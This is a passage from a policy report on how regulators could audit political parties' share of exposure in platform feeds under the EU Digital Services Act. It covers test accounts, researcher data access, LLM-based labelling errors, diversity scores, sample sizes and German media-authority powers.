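| Sock-puppet accounts | What the platform shows to users with a known, controlled history | What real users see, or whether supporters' likes explain the result |
| Data donated by users | What real people watched | What the platform passed over, or what people who don't donate see |
| Researcher access under Article 40 of the DSA | Potentially reach and ranking data for all users | Anything unrelated to systemic risks in the EU |
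| Yearly audits under Article 37 of the DSA | Whether the platform meets its DSA duties | Whether a party's share is adequate, since the DSA sets no share |
| Experiments inside the platform | How a change in the ranking alters each group's share | Which share a group deserves |

An artificial account is useful only if the platform treats it like the kind of user it imitates. In *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, Yan and Wu (2026) trained 20 accounts to look left-leaning or right-leaning. Watching partisan videos had not been enough in a pilot, so the accounts searched for well-known partisan channels and watched 50 of their videos a day for three days. Yan and Wu then checked whether TikTok's recommendations matched each account's intended leaning, and found that only 17 did. Without this check, an audit might report that right-wing users get a balanced feed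 when TikTok had never registered the accounts as right-wing. They also found that TikTok showed the accounts largely the same comments under a video, but in a markedly different order for a quarter of the videos, which an audit of the feed alone would miss.

It is also difficult to choose what to compare the feed with. About half of X's "For You" feed comes from accounts the user does not follow. A chronological feed contains none of these posts, so auditors cannot use it to test how X ranks them. Ye and colleagues therefore compared their partisan accounts with accounts that followed both sides. This shows whether X treats left-wing and right-wing followers differently, but not whether the balanced accounts' feed leans one way.

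Researchers can avoid having to imitate users by asking real users to donate their data, which EU data-protection law lets them request and pass on. But a watch history lists only the videos that someone saw. If a party is missing from it, researchers cannot tell whether the ranking system excluded the party's videos or there were none to show.

Only an experiment can separate the effect of the ranking from everything else. Suppose a platform assigns one percent of its users at random to a version that ignores replies, and a party's share falls from 26 to 20 percent in that group. The weight on replies then accounts for the six percentage points, because the two groups are otherwise alike. Platforms run such tests all the time, and researchers asked for access to the results, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), notes on a keynote by Katrin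 Weller of the research institute GESIS. But the company runs the experiment, and a small test group cannot show how parties would change their videos if everyone got the new ranking.

### How Article 40 has worked since late 2025

Under Article 40, researchers can apply to the platform for public data, such as posts and view counts, and to a national regulator for non-public data. The regulator in the platform's home country decides on applications for non-public data. That is usually Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 covered services at the time of its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). In August 2026 the European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT (as a search engine) to the covered services (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026).

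Whether researchers get access to public data depends heavily on the platform. Bruns reports that X rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters. When the Commission fined X in December 2025, it held that charging researchers for public data can unlawfully restrict their access. It also held that a platform may not reject researchers merely because they belong to no institution, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the X fine reveals about data access under Article 40*. On 16 July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply and gave the company six months to carry it out (Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026)).

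The route to non-public data opened on 28 October 2025. That day, two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities asked for TikTok data on paid political content around the 2024 Romanian election, including posts that users had reported and TikTok's internal moderation guidelines. The Irish regulator rejected the request on 19 February 2026, on five of seven points. *If at first you don’t succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026), written by two members of the team, describes what went wrong. The team had not sufficiently justified the data and periods it asked for, or shown that its security was good enough. It had also failed to prove that its members were researchers, because it submitted the documents in a language that is not official in Ireland.

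The regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Bruns notes that they had approved none by mid-September.

Some of this is because the procedure is new, and the first team concedes that it applied before the regulators had published guidance. But the procedure would suit a pluralism duty badly even if it ran smoothly. A decision takes about 80 working days, so a researcher who applies when a campaign begins gets an answer after the vote. The data are for research on systemic risks, including risks to media pluralism, so a German authority could not simply use the procedure to collect evidence for its own case. Goanta and Iamnitchi also expect contracts to stop researchers from sharing the data outside their team. Neither a platform accused of hiding a party nor the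 party itself could then recalculate the result.

### Yearly audits under Article 37

Very large platforms must pay an independent auditor once a year to check whether they meet their DSA duties. The auditor has a right to the relevant data and, unlike university researchers, may enter the company's premises. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the company has a month to say what it will change or why it will not.

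The auditors sometimes contradict the company that pays them. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI Consulting rated Pornhub as failing to protect minors for the second year running. Pornhub had again refused to check every user's age, so the previous year's bad rating had not changed the service. The article traces four topics, none of them pluralism, through the 2026 filings of 12 services: the EU guidelines on minors, age checks, generative AI and scams.

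Under the DSA, an auditor could give a platform a clean report even if one party had almost vanished from the feed, as long as the platform had properly assessed and reduced the risks. If lawmakers added a measurable pluralism duty, these auditors would have enough access to check it for all users.

### Deciding which post belongs to which group

If the law requires counting posts by author, an auditor needs little more than a list of official accounts. This method makes few errors, but it leaves out posts by supporters, who supply much of the AfD's reach. Counting by viewpoint means interpreting every post. TikTok showed the accounts run by Pecher and colleagues more than 80,000 different videos, too many to label by hand, so the researchers had the language model GPT-4.1 label each one from its description and a transcript of its audio.

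They first tested the model on videos that people had labelled. It correctly identified whether a video was about US politics in 96.5 percent of cases and which side the video took in 94 percent. For the other polarising topics, it identified the side taken in between 90 percent of cases (vaccination) and 100 percent (the flat-earth theory). These are good results, but the test for each topic used only 50 videos, so 94 percent means three mistakes, and the true accuracy could plausibly be from 84 to 98 percent. The researchers also found the test videos by searching for phrases such as "proof earth is flat", which probably turn up clearer statements than an ordinary feed contains.

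Short texts are harder to label. In Yan and Wu's test, GPT-4o matched the final human labels on 84 of 100 TikTok comments. The two human labellers agreed with each other no better than the model agreed with their final labels, so many of the comments are probably ambiguous. Both tests also involved only two political camps, whereas a German video demanding a higher minimum wage could come from the SPD, the Greens, the Left or the BSW.

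The average error rate matters less than whether the rate differs between parties. Suppose a feed contains 1,000 posts by parties, and party C wrote 200 of them, or 20 percent. If the software misses a fifth of every party's posts, it finds 160 of C's and 640 of the others', so C's share is still 20 percent. If it misses a fifth of C's posts but only 5 percent of the others', it finds 160 and 760, and C's share drops to 17.4 percent. The auditor would then report a shortfall that does not exist. Collecting more posts would not help, because the software would miss the new ones at the same rates.

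Unequal errors are likely in practice, because software can more easily identify the videos of parties that use many hashtags, such as the AfD.

If the software assigns posts to the wrong party instead of overlooking them, even equal error rates distort the result. Suppose it credits 6 percent of C's posts to others and 6 percent of the others' posts to C. C's measured share is then 0.94 × 20 + 0.06 × 80 = 23.6 percent. An auditor who knows both error rates can correct this:

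true share = (measured share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Here that gives (0.236 − 0.06) ÷ (0.94 − 0.06) = 0.20. But the auditor can learn the rates only from a sample that people have labelled, and for a small party that sample must be large enough to contain a few hundred of its posts.

### Measuring diversity with one number

Researchers on news recommendation have tried to express diversity as a single score. Sanne Vrijenhoek and colleagues published the best-known framework, RADio, in 2022. It can compare a recommendation list with the user's past reading, with other users' lists or with the whole supply of articles. For an airtime duty, the useful comparison is between P(x), the share group x is supposed to have, and Q(x), its share of the feed after weighting by rank. With M(x) as the average of the two, the score is

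D = ½ Σₓ P(x) log₂(P(x) / M(x)) + ½ Σₓ Q(x) log₂(Q(x) / M(x))

The score is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common.

In the earlier feed of ten posts, party A had an exposure share of 72 percent and party B had 28 percent. If the target is half each, D is about 0.039. Swapping B's post with A's top post changes the shares to 45 percent for A and 55 percent for B, and D falls to 0.002. If B disappears from the feed, D rises to 0.31.

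A regulator could use such a score to track whether a feed is becoming more balanced from month to month, but it would work badly as a legal test. The score would also be 0.039 if B had 72 percent and A had 28, so a regulator could not tell from it which party had lost out. The score also changes little when a small party is excluded. If a party that should have 5 percent disappears and the others gain in proportion, D is only 0.025, which is better than the score for the feed where both parties appear. An airtime duty protects each group, so a regulator has to check each group's share separately.

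The choice of rank weights can also change the result. Ye and colleagues used weights that fall much more slowly than the logarithmic ones. In their curve for a feed of 500 posts, the eighth post has a weight of about 0.92, compared with 0.315 on the logarithmic scale. With their weights, A's share in the example would be 66 percent instead of 72. They derived the curve from a finding that the top fifth of an account's videos gets more than 70 percent of its views. That finding is about which videos become popular and provides little evidence of how far people scroll.

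### One audit, step by step

Suppose German law required a large video platform to give each significant party an adequate share of the party videos shown to new users, and defined "adequate" as at least four fifths of the party's share under graduated equality. Party C's share under graduated equality is 20 percent, so its minimum would be 16 percent. An authority could audit compliance as follows.

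1. It publishes the question before it collects any data: whose feed it will examine, for how long, which accounts count as C's, how it will weight rank and what baseline graduated equality gives C. Otherwise it could choose the method that produces the result it wants.
2. It sets up test accounts in Germany that vary in age, sex and region but show no party preference. It checks that they receive normal feeds and repeats the test in several waves, the approach that Dreyer and Schulz recommended to die medienanstalten for detecting changes in a ranking.
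3. It labels the videos, using the list of official accounts first and software only where the list is not enough. People who cannot see the software's answers check a random sample for each party.
4. It calculates each party's share, corrects it for labelling errors and works out the margin of error.
5. It runs a second set of accounts with profiling switched off and compares the two feeds.
6. It applies the tolerance in the law, finding a breach only if C's share is below 16 percent by more than the margin of error.
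7. It sends its data, labels and calculations to the platform and publishes the platform's reply with the findings. The platform might show that a mislabelled account or a spam attack explains the result. The authority should not identify the test accounts until it has finished collecting, because the platform could treat them differently.

If C has 13 percent of the party videos in the personalised feed and 20 percent in the non-personalised one, personalisation is the likely cause of the gap. If C has 13 percent in both, the cause is more likely to be something the feeds share, such as a preference for popular videos or a lack of videos from C. New guidance makes this comparison cleaner. Europe's data-protection authorities say in the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) that a platform should stop collecting data for profiling while a user has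 the non-profiling option switched on, and that it should present the options equally and not nudge users towards the personalised one.

### How many posts and accounts?

An authority that looks at too few posts will mistake chance for bias. Suppose it wants to distinguish a true share of 25 percent from a baseline of 20. It accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The number of independent party posts it needs is

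n = [(1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80) + 0.84 × √(0.25 × 0.75)) ÷ 0.05]² ≈ 530

To detect a shortfall of the same size, a true share of 15 percent, it needs about 470.

Posts in one feed are not independent, however, because an account that has seen one AfD video is more likely to see another. With 50 party posts per account and a correlation of 0.1 between posts in the same account, the authority must multiply the required number of posts by 1 + (50 − 1) × 0.1 = 5.9. It then needs about 3,100 posts, or some 62 accounts. Running each account for longer hardly helps, since even with 500 posts per account the authority would need 54 accounts. If it tests seven parties and wants to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, it needs nearly 100 accounts.

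The Potsdam study's 72 TikTok accounts would be about right for one such comparison if they had all behaved alike.

The viewing time is manageable. If one video in a hundred comes from a party, an account has to receive 5,000 videos to collect 50 party posts. At 20 seconds each, that takes 28 hours, or about four weeks at an hour a day. The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption that the authority would have to check in a pilot. The same viral video can also reach many accounts, which makes their feeds resemble each other, so the real margin of error is larger than calculated here.

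The margin of error can determine whether the authority can prove a breach. Party C's minimum share is 16 percent. If the authority measures 15 percent from 3,100 posts, the true share probably lies between 12 and 18 percent, so it has not proved a breach. If it measures 12 percent, the range is roughly 9 to 15 percent, so it has proved a breach because the whole range is below the minimum.

### When a large model does the ranking

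None of these steps requires the authority to understand how the ranking works, so they also apply to a feed ranked by a large neural network. Finding the reason for a result is harder. In X's current system, an inspector could still look up how much a predicted reply adds to a post's score. But the prediction comes from a network with a vast number of internal values, and no single value explains why the network predicts more replies to one party's posts than to another's.

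The inspector can test the network instead of reading it. For a model that processes the wording of posts, the authority could have the platform score 1,000 pairs of posts that are identical except for the party's name. If the version with "SPD" regularly scores lower than the one with "CDU", the name affects the score. This test would find nothing in a network that uses only engagement records, like the one whose code X published in January 2026. For such a network, the inspector would have to keep the records the same and change which account posted.

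Language models can also react to small changes in phrasing. A post about a "rent cap" may get a different score from one about "price controls for housing", although both describe the same law. The authority should test many phrasings of each post and check that the party's name affects the score more than the wording does. If engineers steer the model with written instructions, adding one sentence could reorder millions of feeds without retraining, so the platform would have to archive the instructions along with the model.

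The model may have a political lean. Rettenberger, Reischl and Schutera tested this in *Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) by giving open models the statements from the Wahl-O-Mat, Germany's official voting-advice questionnaire. The larger models' answers agreed more with left-leaning parties. This does not show that such a model would rank left-wing posts higher, and newer models may answer differently, but it is a good reason to run the paired test before a platform introduces a new ranker. The auditor's labelling tool carries the same risk. If it and the ranker come from the same model, both may misread the same party's posts, and the mistake would be hard to notice.

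Because of frequent updates, a four-week audit may cover several versions of the ranking system, which makes it difficult to say what the audit tested. The platform could solve much of this problem by recording the version number with every ranking and keeping a working copy of each version for, say, a year. It would also have to keep the candidate posts and user data used to produce a random sample of rankings. The authority could then rerun a disputed ranking from this sample, but it would be handling sensitive data about what people watch.

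### Which duty is easiest to check?

A quota is the easiest duty to audit. If every fifth recommendation must come from an outlet with public-value status, a test account that receives 500 recommendations should get at least 100 from outlets on the official list. Auditors can check the outlets against the list without interpreting any posts, and they don't need to estimate a margin of error because the rule applies to each feed rather than to an average. A platform could still cheat by recognising test accounts and showing them compliant feeds, so the authority would want to check the results against data donated by users.

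A ban on discrimination is the hardest to check from outside. The authority needs no baseline, but it must show that the platform treated comparable posts differently without good reason. When Prama and colleagues tried to isolate such a difference on X, their model left most of the variation unexplained. If the platform has to open its system to the authority, the authority could run paired tests and look for an adjustment that applies to only one outlet.

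An authority auditing for adequate representation does not have to prove why a group gets little exposure, because a group can have too little even if nobody has treated it unfairly. About 60 test accounts can measure how much exposure the group gets among new users, and the platform's own records could show this for all users. But these measurements cannot show whether the exposure is adequate until somebody decides what share is enough, and data cannot settle that question.

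### What the German regulators can use

In a discrimination case, the state media authorities can already demand documents on the ranking and question the engineers. They can also commission studies with test accounts. They have no general right to ranking data outside discrimination cases. The Landesanstalt für Medien NRW wants the Commission and the national regulators to enforce Article 40 strictly, because it considers independent research necessary to balance the platforms' assessments of their own risks.

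*Federal states propose new digital media treaty* (Meese, 2025) describes the authorities' own software, an AI tool called KIVI that searches online platforms for illegal content. Part 1 of the planned treaty, which the heads of the state governments plan to sign by January 2027, would give such tools a legal basis in a new section 109a. The draft that the Senat von Berlin sent to the city's parliament requires a person to check every suspected breach promptly. If the check does not confirm the suspicion, the authority must delete the personal data within 30 days. It must also validate the software before using it and regularly afterwards, and publish the main results once a year. Platforms would have to provide a suitable interface on request, as far as this is technically and economically reasonable.

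KIVI could not audit a pluralism duty in this form. It looks for single posts that break the law, whereas an exposure share depends on thousands of lawful posts and how often the platform shows them. The interface would supply a post's content, author, date and user interactions, but not its position in anyone's feed. An auditor would also have to keep lawful posts long enough for the platform to dispute their labels, but the deletion rule would remove much of this material.

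The states could adapt the section for a pluralism audit, but they would have to allow the authorities to record what test accounts receive, label lawful posts by political group and keep those posts until the case is over. The labelling is delicate because a state body would be sorting citizens' posts by political opinion. Restricting the labels to official accounts of parties and associations would avoid most of this problem but would miss their supporters. The draft's interface duty also leaves the E-Commerce Directive unchanged, so a platform based in Ireland could invoke the country-of-origin principle to refuse the request.
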